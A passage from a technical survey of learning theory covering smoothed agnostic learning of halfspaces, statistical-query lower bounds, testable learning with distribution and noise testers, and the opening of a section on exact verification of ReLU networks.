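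*Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (Koehler and Wu, 2025) connects this to the benchmark. Let F(x) be the average of f(x + τz) over the noise, where f is the rule that attains opt_τ. The average distance between F(x) and the label is exactly 2·opt_τ. If some polynomial is within 2ε of F on average, then, apart from sampling error, the fitted polynomial's average distance from the label is at most 2·opt_τ + 2ε, and the classifier's error is at most opt_τ + ε.

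It remains to show that a polynomial can approximate F. The rule f jumps from −1 to +1 at its boundary, and for some input distributions no low-degree polynomial can follow the jump. Averaging over the noise turns the jump into a smooth slope. To see why, one can cut f off far from the data and write it as a sum of waves. The averaging multiplies a wave of frequency ω by e^(−τ²ω²/2). At τ = 0.1, a wave that repeats every 0.63 units keeps 61% of its height, while one that repeats every 0.13 units keeps about eight millionths. Slow waves therefore make up nearly all of F, and a polynomial of moderate degree can follow them over the range that contains most of the data.

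### Intrinsic dimension and surface area

Chandrasekaran and colleagues made two assumptions about the class of rules. The first is low intrinsic dimension: each rule depends only on the input's position along at most k directions, which the learner doesn't know. A halfspace has intrinsic dimension 1, and a combination of k halfspaces has at most k. Because of this assumption, the proof only has to show that a polynomial approximates the rule within that k-dimensional space. A change of coordinates then gives a polynomial of the same degree in all d variables.

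The second assumption bounds the Gaussian surface area Γ, which measures the size of a rule's boundary, weighted by Gaussian density. It is the probability that a standard Gaussian point falls outside the yes region but within distance δ of it, divided by δ, as δ goes to zero. A halfspace has Γ of at most 0.4, while the rule that switches every 0.1 units has Γ of about 10. For an intersection of k halfspaces, which answers yes only where all k do, Γ is at most of order √(log k). For any convex region in k dimensions, it is at most of order k^(1/4).

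Their proof uses the surface area in its first step:

1. Set aside a small part of the noise and average the rule over that part alone. If the rule has little boundary, this rarely makes much difference.
2. Rewrite the result as a weighted average in which the input x appears only in the weights. The weights are an explicit exponential function, so x no longer appears inside the unknown rule.
3. Replace the exponential by the first terms of its Taylor series, which gives a polynomial in x.

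For inputs in the unit ball, the degree is of order (Γ/ε)⁴·ln(1/ε)/τ². Ignoring the constant factor, this is about 46 billion when Γ = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.

Koehler and Wu average over all the noise at once, so they don't need the first step or any bound on surface area. For inputs with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, their degree is of order

(ln(1/ε) + k·ln(1/τ)) / τ²

This is about 690 for a halfspace at the same τ and ε, and about 2,800 for k = 10, again without the constant.

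### Conditions on the inputs

The examples must be i.i.d., but the learner needs neither a formula for the input distribution nor a base measure. The results cover discrete distributions, including ones that appear in hardness proofs for ordinary agnostic learning. The main restriction is on the tails, because polynomials grow quickly far from the origin and a few extreme inputs can ruin the fit.

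The proof by Chandrasekaran and colleagues works when the probability of exceeding t in any direction falls at least as fast as e^(−t^(1+α)) for some α > 0, up to scaling. It fails at α = 0, where the tails are exponential. Koehler and Wu solved that case, but with a polynomial degree of order (ε⁻¹(k/τ)ᵏ) raised to a multiple of 1/τ. For a halfspace with τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the degree is about 10³⁰ if the multiple is 1. The result shows that learning is possible in principle, but the degree is too large for practical use.

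The method extends to distributions that satisfy Carleman's condition, which limits how fast the averages of x², x⁴, x⁶ and so on may grow. The condition guarantees that no other distribution has the same averages for all powers of x. Without a condition like this, a smooth function may have no good polynomial approximation of any degree.

An operator can guarantee bounded inputs by clipping them, so this assumption is much easier to defend than a Gaussian one. But scaling high-dimensional data to fit the unit ball can make τ very small. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each lies between 0 and 1, the photograph's length can be up to 388, so fitting it into the unit ball means dividing by 388. Noise of a tenth of the range on each value then becomes τ = 0.00026, and the factor 1/τ² is about 15 million.

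Data without a natural notion of small Gaussian noise need a different benchmark. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that Yiwen Kou and Raghu Meka showed how to learn halfspaces efficiently with bit-flipping noise, for discrete distributions with light enough tails.

### The cost at realistic noise levels

The case of halfspaces through the centre and exactly Gaussian inputs, with standard deviation 1 in every direction, is simple enough to calculate without unknown constants. The table shows the degree at which the standard polynomial expansion of the noisy halfspace is accurate enough for an excess error of ε, and the number of coefficients a polynomial of that degree has in 100 variables. The third column gives opt_τ when one of the halfspaces fits every label.

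| τ | ε | opt_τ with perfect labels | Degree | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 3 | 180,000 |
| 1 | 1% | 25% | 5 | 100 million |
| 0.5 | 5% | 15% | 7 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.5 | 1% | 15% | 15 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.1 | 5% | 3.2% | about 65 | 10⁴⁷ |
| 0.1 | 1% | 3.2% | about 240 | 10⁸⁸ |

At τ = 1, regression needs 180,000 coefficients, which is feasible, but the guarantee allows 30% error even on data that a halfspace fits perfectly. At τ = 0.1, the guarantee is informative but the computation is impossible. No row has both a useful error bound and a practical running time for 100 inputs.

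An operator who runs the regression at a low degree can still measure the classifier's error on fresh test examples without this theory. The theorem also guarantees that no halfspace does much better when noise is added to its inputs, but only if the regression is run at the degrees in the table.

In some cases, the smoothed benchmark is close to the ordinary one. If the density of the inputs in every direction is at most M, the noise raises a halfspace's error by at most about 0.8·M·τ. For Gaussian inputs, M is 0.4, so τ = 0.03 keeps the increase to about one percentage point. The learner then competes with the best halfspace in the ordinary sense, but 1/τ² is about 1,000. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove similar results for any function of k halfspaces and for inputs that already contain Gaussian noise, such as measurements. For these noisy inputs, their running time is exponential in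 a power of k, whereas the earlier running time for functions of halfspaces was doubly exponential in k.

### Intersections of halfspaces and margins

Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant passes ten linear tests, each a weighted sum of income, debts and so on. The bank's rule is an intersection of ten halfspaces. For inputs in the unit ball, Chandrasekaran and colleagues first project the data onto random directions, which reduces the number of variables to a polynomial in k, Γ and 1/ε. They then run the regression in the smaller space. For k halfspaces, the number of examples is

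k^(poly(log k/(τε)))

where "poly" stands for some fixed polynomial. The running time is polynomial in this number and in d, so the number of input variables no longer affects the exponent.

This also gives a result about margins that involves no noise at all. In learning with a margin γ, the benchmark counts a rule as wrong on an example if moving the input by a distance of at most γ could make its answer wrong. The learner thus competes only with rules that have few inputs near their boundary. If an input is farther than γ from the boundary of an intersection of k halfspaces, noise of level τ changes the answer with probability at most

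k·e^(−γ²/(2τ²))

For an input inside the intersection, the noise must cross one of k flat faces to move it outside. Each face is at least γ away, so the Gaussian tail bounds the probability of crossing it. For an input outside, the intersection is a convex region at least γ away, and the noise reaches it with probability at most e^(−γ²/(2τ²)).

With k = 10, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a noise level of τ = 0.025 keeps this probability below 0.5%. A learner that matches the smoothed benchmark is then at most half a percentage point above the margin benchmark. The resulting bound is k^(poly(log k/(γε))), while the best earlier bound, from Rosa Arriaga and Santosh Vempala in 1999, was about k^(k/(εγ²)).

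The new bound grows much more slowly with the number of halfspaces, k, but this doesn't help when k is small. For the ten loan tests with γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the 1999 bound is about e^(230,000), leaving out constants and some logarithms. Koehler and Wu's detailed calculation gives the new bound an exponent of about 1.6 × 10¹³ on this example, which they reduce to about 900,000 when the labels fit the rule perfectly. All three bounds are far beyond what any computer could handle.

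### How much better an algorithm could be

All known algorithms for smoothed agnostic learning are forms of polynomial regression. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* gives strong evidence that no other approach would be much faster for halfspaces.

The evidence concerns statistical-query algorithms, which have no access to individual examples. Such an algorithm chooses a function of the input and label with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the distribution, with an error up to a chosen tolerance. For example, a query could estimate how often the label is yes when the first input variable is positive. Averaging over about 1/tolerance² real examples gives such an answer, so a query with tolerance d^(−m) corresponds to about d^(2m) examples. Many standard learning methods, including polynomial regression, fit this model.

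The theorem holds even when the inputs are exactly Gaussian and the learner knows it. Any statistical-query algorithm for smoothed agnostic learning of halfspaces needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d, or a query with a tolerance smaller than d^(−m), where m is of order

ln(1/ε) + 1/(τ + ε)²

The best algorithm has an exponent of order ln(1/ε)/τ², up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound adds the two terms, while the algorithm's exponent multiplies them. At τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 87 and the product is 460. At τ = 0.5 and the same ε, they are about 8 and 18. Both expressions leave out constants, so these numbers only compare how the two bounds scale. The lower bound still rules out any statistical-query algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/τ together.

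The proof has two parts:

1. If no polynomial of degree m comes close to the noisy halfspace, there is a way to generate labels along one hidden direction so that the yes inputs and the no inputs agree with a Gaussian on the averages of x, x² and so on up to xᵐ. Some noise-tolerant halfspace still predicts the labels better than chance. A statistical-query algorithm cannot find the hidden direction without very many queries or a very accurate one.
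2. The degree must in fact be large. One can build a distribution that agrees with a Gaussian on m such averages but avoids many of the values within each interval of length 1/√m, like a comb with missing teeth. A halfspace can exploit these gaps if τ and ε are much smaller than 1/√m, so at τ = 0.1 the construction works only for m well below 100.

The first part applies to many other classes. For each, the degree of the best polynomial determines the complexity of statistical-query algorithms, so regression is nearly optimal among these algorithms.

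How much harder a high intrinsic dimension makes learning depends on the input distribution. With exactly Gaussian inputs, polynomial regression with degree of order ln(1/ε)/τ² works for every yes/no rule, whatever its intrinsic dimension. For general light-tailed inputs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove a statistical-query lower bound with an exponent of order min(k, Γ), so some dependence on k or Γ is unavoidable. Assuming Gaussian inputs therefore helps even when the benchmark is smoothed.

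### Neural networks with noisy weights

One can also smooth the system that generates the labels. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) lets an adversary choose all the weights of a network, then adds Gaussian noise of level τ to every one. The learner sees random inputs with the noisy network's exact outputs and must predict the output with mean squared error at most ε. It succeeds if it does so in time polynomial in the input dimension, the number and size of the weights, 1/ε and 1/τ.

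The networks consist of ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum and replace it with zero if it is negative. For networks of depth 2, which have one hidden layer, an efficient algorithm already existed for Gaussian inputs. The algorithm fails on degenerate networks, for example when two neurons are nearly identical, and the noise on the weights makes such networks unlikely.

Daniely and colleagues prove that this does not extend to depth 3, even with Gaussian inputs. They also prove that no efficient learner exists for depth 2 when each input is a string of independent random bits plus Gaussian noise, even though both the weights and the inputs are then smoothed.

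Both theorems assume that local pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator stretches n random bits into a much longer string, for instance n² bits, and computes each output bit from a fixed number of the input bits. No efficient algorithm can reliably tell its output from truly random bits. The existence of these generators is unproven, but a concrete candidate has withstood all known attacks. The theorems apply to every efficient algorithm, including stochastic gradient descent, which falls outside the statistical-query model because it processes examples one at a time. They apply even if the learner may return any predictor, not just a network of the same shape.

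However, the adversary chooses τ as well as the weights, and a smaller τ only gives the learner more time. The theorems therefore show that tiny noise doesn't make learning efficient in general, but they don't rule out efficient learning when the noise is large. They are also worst-case over the network before noise is added, and nothing suggests that the networks people want to learn resemble the ones in the proof.

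Koehler and Wu have since obtained a positive result for much simpler networks, which average the outputs of many ReLU or sigmoid neurons with weight vectors of length 1. For a fixed ε and inputs with light enough tails, polynomial regression comes within ε of the best such network's mean squared error in time polynomial in the number of inputs. The labels may be arbitrary and the weights need no noise. Their result avoids the hardness by limiting the size of the weights and allowing only one layer of neurons. Both papers concern learning a network from examples, not verifying an existing one.

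### Learning from positive examples only

In learning from positive examples, the learner receives only random inputs whose correct answer is yes, but its classifier must be accurate on all inputs, including those whose answer is no. For example, a hospital may have records of confirmed patients but no reliable list of people without the disease.

Without further assumptions, this is impossible even for halfspaces in the plane if the learner has to return a halfspace. Take three equally spaced points on a line. Half of all inputs fall on the middle point, with the answer yes, and the other half fall on one of the two end points, with the answer no. The learner sees only the middle point, however much data it gets. Any halfspace that contains the middle point also contains at least one end point, and if all the no inputs are there, the classifier is wrong half the time.

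Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, add a second source of data. The learner also receives unlabelled inputs from a reference distribution μ. The true input distribution D must satisfy

D(A) ≤ μ(A)^(1/q)/σ

for every set A of inputs, with known constants σ and q ≥ 1. At q = 1 this is the usual cap from smoothed analysis, and a larger q allows D to be more concentrated. Under this assumption every class of finite VC dimension becomes learnable. The number of examples needed from each source is about

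(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q)

where 1 − δ is the confidence. For halfspaces in the plane, with VC dimension 3, 95% confidence, ε = 0.05, σ = 0.5 and q = 1, this is about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. At σ = 0.01 it is about 24 million, and at σ = 0.5 and q = 2 about 15 million.

Plain ERM fails here because the rule "always yes" makes no mistakes on positive examples. Lee and colleagues' algorithm instead solves a series of constrained optimisation problems, and its classifier need not belong to the original class. They prove that no learner restricted to rules from the class can always succeed, even with the reference data. In the three-point example, a classifier that answers yes only where two opposite halfspaces overlap can pick out the middle point, but no single halfspace can.

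The learner needs samples from μ but not its density, which is a realistic requirement. If half the people in the hospital's survey come from the population it serves, then σ is at least 0.5, whoever the other half are. If the hospital has a few candidate surveys and only one satisfies the cap, a version of the method still works. Learners in the online setting needed no access to the base measure, but they received the correct label after every prediction.

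The cap itself is harder to justify. The learner gets only positive samples from D, so it cannot check whether the survey covers the healthy people the hospital will see. If the survey misses a large group of them, the classifier may be wrong on the whole group without any sign of it in the data.

A fast version of the algorithm also requires that at least a known fraction of inputs be positive and that low-degree polynomials with a lower limit on their values approximate the rules well under μ. The required degree typically grows like a power of 1/ε, and a known lower bound shows that statistical-query algorithms cannot avoid complexity exponential in 1/ε. The approximation has to hold only under μ, from which the learner has samples, so in some cases the learner can test this condition by comparing averages of powers of the inputs with those of a known distribution.

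## Learners that test their own distributional assumption

A learner designed for Gaussian inputs has no guarantee on other inputs, and its user usually can't tell which kind the data are. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, proposed pairing such a learner with a tester, an approach now known as testable learning. The tester examines the data and either rejects or accepts them. The pair has to meet two conditions:

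- Soundness: whatever the distribution of inputs and labels, it is unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner's error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by more than ε.
- Completeness: if the inputs really follow the assumed distribution, the tester accepts with high probability.

Without completeness, a tester could simply reject everything. The labels may be arbitrary, so this is a form of agnostic learning.

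Fresh test data cannot replace the tester, because it measures the classifier's error but not that of the best rule in the class. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the trained classifier is wrong on 25% of fresh examples. The learner has succeeded if no rule in the class has an error below 24%. But the same 25% could also occur when some rule is almost perfect and the learner missed it because the inputs weren't Gaussian. Testable learning is useful for deciding whether the class contains a better rule, but an operator who only needs to know whether 25% is acceptable can do without it.

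### Checking only what the proof uses

No finite number of samples is enough to check that the inputs are Gaussian. Suppose D picks points at random from a huge collection drawn from a Gaussian. D is at total variation distance 1 from the Gaussian, but its samples look Gaussian until a point repeats. A tester may accept D as long as the learner still works on it. For halfspaces it does, so the tester only has to check the properties of the Gaussian that the learner's proof uses.

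Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's learner uses the same polynomial regression as the learners that compete with noise-tolerant classifiers. The proof requires that, in every direction, few inputs lie far from the centre and a strip of width ε contains only a share of order ε of the inputs. It requires the strip condition because this learner competes with ordinary halfspaces, and no noise smooths the jump at their boundary.

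Both properties hold if the low-degree moments of the data are close to those of a Gaussian. A moment is the average of a product of powers of the input variables, such as x₁⁴x₂², and its degree is the sum of the exponents, here 6. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Reject if any variable exceeds a large cut-off too often. Otherwise discard the few examples that exceed it, since a handful of huge values could swamp the averages.
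2. Compute every moment up to degree k.
3. Compare each one with its Gaussian value. This value is zero if any power is odd. Otherwise each power a contributes a factor (a − 1)(a − 3)···1, so x₁⁴x₂² should average 3 × 1 = 3. Reject if any moment is off by more than a small tolerance.
4. Otherwise accept and run the regression.

A test that checks only low-degree moments can miss large deviations from a Gaussian. Suppose a variable equals 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Its first five moments match those of a standard Gaussian exactly, and its sixth is 9 instead of 15. Spreading the probability at 0 over a tiny interval around 0 hardly changes the moments, but a halfspace can then split the interval, and no low-degree polynomial can approximate the halfspace well there. Even if the moments match perfectly, the test has to check them up to about degree 310 to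 rule out a point at the centre with more than 10% of the probability.

### The number of moments

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester uses moments up to degree ln⁴(1/ε)/ε⁴, which is about 281,000 at ε = 0.1. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁸⁷ such moments, and each must match its Gaussian value to about 562,000 decimal places. The running time for d variables is on the order of d^(1/ε⁴), ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent.

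Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022), in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, reduced the exponent to about 1/ε². Their proof sandwiches each rule between two polynomials, one never above the rule and one never below it, with an average gap of at most ε under the assumed distribution. The gap is a polynomial, so its average depends only on the distribution's moments. If the data's moments nearly match those of the assumed distribution, the average gap is small on the data too, and either polynomial approximates the rule well there. The distance between a rule and a single polynomial is not a polynomial, so matching moments does not directly control it.

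The table counts the moments in both versions. For the improved one it takes the degree to be exactly 1/ε², without constants or logarithms.

| Variables | ε | Moments, original degree | Moments, degree 1/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 2 × 10²³ | 5 million |
| 10 | 10% | 10⁴⁸ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 100 | 25% | 10¹⁴² | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 100 | 10% | 10³⁸⁷ | 9 × 10⁵⁸ |

Checking five million moments is manageable, but a guarantee that allows 25 percentage points of excess error is very weak. At high degrees, even one moment can be impractical to estimate from samples. For example, over 90% of the Gaussian average of x¹⁰⁰ comes from values more than 9 standard deviations from zero, which occur about twice in 10¹⁹ draws.

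The test accounts for little of these running times. Learning halfspaces under a Gaussian assumption already takes about d^(1/ε²) steps when the assumption goes unchecked. Gollakota and colleagues show that testing the assumption also adds almost nothing to the best known running time for several other classes.

### Classes that are harder to test than to learn

For some classes, testing requires many more samples than learning. Gollakota and colleagues explain the difference with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. It is computed by drawing m inputs from the assumed distribution, labeling each by a coin toss, and finding the rule in the class whose agreement with the labels is farthest from 50%. The score is twice that distance, so a rule that agrees with 51% of the labels gives a score of 2%. The Rademacher complexity is the average score over all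 draws of inputs and labels.

If the score at m inputs is at most ε/5, then m examples plus a number of order 1/ε² are enough for testable learning. The tester computes the score on the inputs in the data and accepts if it is at most ε/4, and the learner runs ERM. Conversely, if the score is still at least 5ε at M inputs, any tester-learner pair needs at least on the order of √M examples. For halfspaces in 100 variables with ε = 0.1, about 250,000 examples suffice, ignoring constants. The obstacle is computing the score, which requires running ERM on random labels, a task with no known fast method.

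Convex sets show what goes wrong when the score stays high. In high dimension, even among exponentially many Gaussian points, usually none lies in the convex hull of the others. A convex set can therefore contain any chosen subset of them and leave out the rest. Suppose D picks one of M such points at random, and each point is labeled by a coin toss. Some convex set then fits every label. A tester with far fewer than √M samples sees no repeated point, so it can't distinguish D from a true Gaussian and must accept. But the learner has seen only a tiny fraction of the labels, so it is wrong on about half of all inputs.

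Rubinfeld and Vasilyan used this argument to show that testable learning of convex sets takes time exponential in d. If the Gaussian assumption goes unchecked, an algorithm can learn these sets in time about d^(√d) for any fixed accuracy. They proved a similar gap for monotone rules on bit strings, whose answer never changes from yes to no when a bit changes from 0 to 1. Learning these rules takes time about 2^(√d), and testable learning takes about 2ᵈ, so for 100 bits the exponents are roughly 10 and 100, before constants. An error bound for these classes can thus be correct under its assumption even though checking that the assumption is good enough would take too long to be practical.

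### Faster testers and whole families of distributions

A tester-learner can run in polynomial time for halfspaces if it may have a larger error. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) replaces the target error opt + ε, where opt is the error of the best halfspace, with ψ(opt) + ε for some function ψ. In *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (2023), Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues achieve a constant multiple of opt, plus ε. If the constant were 3 and the best halfspace had an error of 8%, the guarantee would allow an error of 24% plus ε.

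Fast testers for halfspaces need far fewer moments. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier ones used only moments up to degree 4, which comes to about 4.6 million moments for 100 variables.

The moment-matching testers need the moments of one particular distribution, and only that distribution is guaranteed to pass. The 2023 tester is universal, meaning that it accepts every distribution that satisfies a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of any smooth function by a constant times the function's average squared slope. Two widely separated clusters violate the inequality, because a function can be 0 on one cluster and 1 on the other, rising only in the empty gap between them. Such a function has a large variance but no slope where the data lie. The inequality holds for every strongly log-concave distribution,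 meaning one whose log-density curves downwards at least as much as that of some Gaussian.

The universal tester checks that high moments are not too large compared with low ones in any direction. For example, the average of (v·x)⁴ should be at most a constant times the square of the average of (v·x)² for every direction v. Since there are infinitely many directions, the tester tries to write the upper bound minus the average of (v·x)⁴ as a sum of squares of polynomials in v. A sum of squares is never negative, so finding one proves the inequality for every direction at once.

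Accepting a whole family of distributions makes the method more realistic, since nobody has to guess the exact distribution in advance. However, customers, patients and photographs often fall into distinct groups, and the Poincaré inequality excludes distributions with well-separated groups.

### Testing the noise in the labels

The exponent 1/ε² comes mainly from allowing arbitrary labels. Learning is much faster under Massart noise, where an adversary flips each label independently with a probability that can vary between inputs but never exceeds some η below 1/2. A learner that relies on this assumption does not detect when the labels are wrong in some other way. Goel and colleagues therefore test the assumptions about noise and inputs together. For halfspaces through the origin, Gaussian inputs and a fixed η, their method runs in polynomial time, and whenever it accepts, the error is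 at most opt + ε.

The method has to show that no other halfspace f is much better than the learner's halfspace h. Where f and h disagree, exactly one of them matches each label, so f can only be better if h is wrong on more than half of the examples there. Checking every f separately would take time exponential in d. Goel and colleagues avoid this in three steps.

1. Run any learner that works under Massart noise to obtain h.
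2. Cut the space into thin strips parallel to the boundary of h, and compare the low-degree moments in each strip with the Gaussian's. If they match, the share of examples on which f and h disagree is close to the angle between their boundaries divided by 180°. A tilt of 18° gives about 10%, whichever way f is tilted.
3. Bound how many of the wrongly labelled examples can lie where f and h disagree. An adversary may have chosen which labels to flip, so these examples need not look Gaussian. The tester only checks that their moments in each strip are not too large.

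The certificate holds for the given data set even if the examples are not i.i.d. This suggests running the fast tester first and using the slower method for arbitrary labels only if the tester rejects.

Goel and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that the test takes more than polynomial time when η reaches 1/2. If every label is a fair coin toss, learning is trivial, because all classifiers are wrong half the time. But a tester that accepts coin tosses must also accept arbitrary labels that hide hard problems, which the learner would then have to solve.

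*Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to halfspaces whose boundary need not pass through the centre. The exponent of d is a power of log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² for the best earlier method. Ordinary learning under the same assumptions has an exponent of order log(1/ε), so testing again adds little to the exponent as ε shrinks.

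Heavy noise is more of a problem because the exponent also contains a factor of about 1/(1 − 2η)². Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that statistical-query algorithms cannot avoid this factor in the testable setting. It is 1.6 at η = 10% but 25 at η = 40%. With 100 variables, that is the difference between 100^1.6, which is about 1,600, and 100²⁵, which is 10⁵⁰.

### Testing training and deployment data together

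All these methods assume that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) drops this assumption. Its learner receives labelled training examples from a known type of distribution, such as a Gaussian, and unlabelled deployment inputs. If the learner accepts, its classifier must have low error on the deployment inputs. If the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, it must accept with high probability. Corrections to conformal prediction need a density ratio or a bound on it, but this method makes no assumption about the deployment inputs.

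One version compares the moments of the deployment inputs with those of the training distribution, then fits a polynomial to the training labels. The proof again uses a polynomial above each rule and one below it, but now requires the average squared gap between them to be small. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so when the moments match, a squared error that is small in training is also small in deployment.

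A second version works for halfspaces through the centre when one of them fits every label. The training data determine that halfspace's direction so precisely that the correct label is in doubt only in a thin wedge around the boundary. The learner counts how many deployment inputs fall in the wedge. If 0.2% of a large sample do, the learner's error on deployment inputs is at most about 0.2%, however much the inputs outside the wedge differ from the training data. This test therefore accepts many harmless shifts that a moment comparison would reject.

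The wedge method alone can need exponentially many samples when a halfspace's boundary is off-centre, because a halfspace that labels almost every point negative gives the learner too few positive examples. In that case, Klivans and colleagues use moments to check that positive points remain rare in deployment, and the classifier labels every point negative.

The table shows how the running times scale for Gaussian inputs, or for random bits with decision trees. The last column uses 100 variables and ε = 0.1 and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent.

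| Class | Labels | Running time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any halfspace | exact | d^(log 1/ε) | 40,000 |
| Any halfspace | arbitrary | d^(1/ε²) | 10²⁰⁰ |
| Decision trees with size s = 100 | arbitrary | d^(log(s/ε)) | about 10¹⁴ |
| Intersections of m = 10 halfspaces | arbitrary | d^(m⁶/ε²) | 10^(200 million) |

The error bound also becomes weaker when labels are arbitrary. Let λ be the smallest sum of training error and deployment error that a single rule in the class can achieve. The bound is a constant multiple of λ, plus ε, and Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. If a shop changes its refund policy, for instance, customers may ask the same questions as before, so the tester accepts even though the old answers are now wrong. If the best single rule is wrong on 2% of the training examples and 30% of the deployment examples, λ is 32% and the bound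 is nearly worthless. An operator without deployment labels can't measure λ, so acceptance gives a numerical error bound only if the operator has some other reason to believe that the correct answers haven't changed.

### Comparing distributions with a limited set of rules

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, study the check inside testable learning as a separate problem. They fix a class F of yes/no rules, called distinguishers. The fooling distance between two distributions is the largest difference, over all rules in F, in the probability of a yes. If F contains every possible yes/no rule, this is total variation distance.

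Testing takes far fewer samples when the class of rules, F, is smaller. Testing whether a distribution equals a given one then takes on the order of VC dimension/ε² samples, regardless of the number of possible inputs. For a class of VC dimension 100 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10,000 samples, ignoring constants, compared with about 10¹⁷ for a full identity test on 100-bit strings. The simple tester estimates the probability that each rule in F outputs yes, which can take far too long even when the sample is small.

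If some rule in F describes exactly the inputs on which a system fails, the system's failure rates on two distributions differ by at most the fooling distance between them. A small decision tree is unlikely to describe all of a chatbot's failures, but an operator could add rules to F for known weaknesses, such as questions that contain a date, and test whether such questions have become more common.

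Bun and colleagues prove that any testable learner for a class F can be turned into a tester for fooling distance. Conversely, such a tester can be turned into a testable learner if the learner can query the label of any input. For halfspaces and decision trees, they obtain learners that return a rule from the class itself.

### Property testers that can abstain

A property tester decides whether a function has some property or differs, on more than a fraction ε of inputs, from every function that has it. An engineer could use a halfspace tester, for instance, to decide whether a linear classifier is worth training. Most such testers assume uniform or Gaussian inputs. In *Testable Testing*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) add a third possible output, "abstain". A yes or no answer must be correct with high probability under every input distribution, and the tester may not abstain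 if the assumed distribution is the true one.

Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues apply the idea to halfspaces in *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026). The table shows how the number of samples or queries grows with the number of variables n at a fixed ε. It omits logarithmic factors except where the sample or query count is itself logarithmic. In a query, the tester chooses an input and receives the function's value at that input.

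| Property | Assumed distribution only | Tester may abstain | Every distribution, no abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction ("and" of some bits or their opposites), samples only | log n | log n | n |
| Conjunction, adaptive queries | constant | constant | n^(1/3) |
| Halfspace, queries | constant | at most n^(2/3) | n |
| Monotone rule, queries chosen in advance | √n | between 2^(n^(1/4)) and 2^(√n) | 2ⁿ |

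For conjunctions, making the tester trustworthy requires no extra resources in this comparison. For monotone rules, the option to abstain helps, but the resources required are still far from √n, so just recognising an unsuitable distribution can be hard.

The halfspace results also show how fragile a tester can be when its distributional assumption goes unchecked. For a tester that uses only samples, about √n are enough if the n variables follow an exact standard Gaussian. If the variance may differ between directions by even 1%, any such tester needs on the order of n^(2/3) samples when ε is small enough. For a million variables, this raises the number from about 1,000 to 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

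### The cost of a rejection

When a tester-learner pair rejects, it returns no classifier. The user can then run a slower method with weaker assumptions, if time allows, or train a classifier without a guarantee. In a related model, PQ learning, the learner returns a classifier with a region where its predictions can be trusted, and abstains only outside that region. But Klivans and colleagues report that PQ learning is as hard as a form of learning that must work under every distribution, which probably takes more than polynomial time even for conjunctions.

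The data may also fail the test for a reason that doesn't matter. Completeness covers only the assumed distribution or family, so a tester may reject anything else. Rounding a standard Gaussian variable to six decimal places raises its variance by about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. This has no practical effect on a classifier, but it far exceeds the tolerance of Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester, which would almost certainly reject the data. A user can loosen the tolerance, but then the proof no longer applies.

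The positive results cover halfspaces, combinations of a few halfspaces, decision trees, small formulas and similar classes, but not modern neural networks.

No one appears to have published an implementation of a tester-learner pair or run one on real data, so it is unclear how often one would accept. The fast testers are simple enough to try. Computing all moments up to degree 4 for 100 variables and a million examples takes about 5 trillion multiplications, which a single graphics processor can do in minutes. A tester for exactly Gaussian inputs would probably reject most real data sets, but the universal tester has a better chance of accepting some.

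## Verifying a trained network for all inputs or for most

Tester-learners examine the data because a learner's guarantee depends on the distribution the data came from. A trained network is a fixed formula, so a verifier can check directly whether any input in a given set makes it violate a required property, without knowing the input distribution.

### Exact verification

An exact verifier receives a ReLU network, a box of inputs (a lower and an upper limit for each input number) and a threshold. It must decide whether the network's output stays at or below the threshold everywhere in the box and, if not, produce an input for which the output exceeds the threshold. For an image classifier, the box might contain every picture whose colour values all lie within 2/255 of those in a given photograph. The output might be a wrong label's score minus the right label's, with a threshold of zero.

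Each neuron is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming quickly finds its maximum. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on/off patterns. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) lists exact verification of ReLU networks as co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to check once found, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as any problem in NP.

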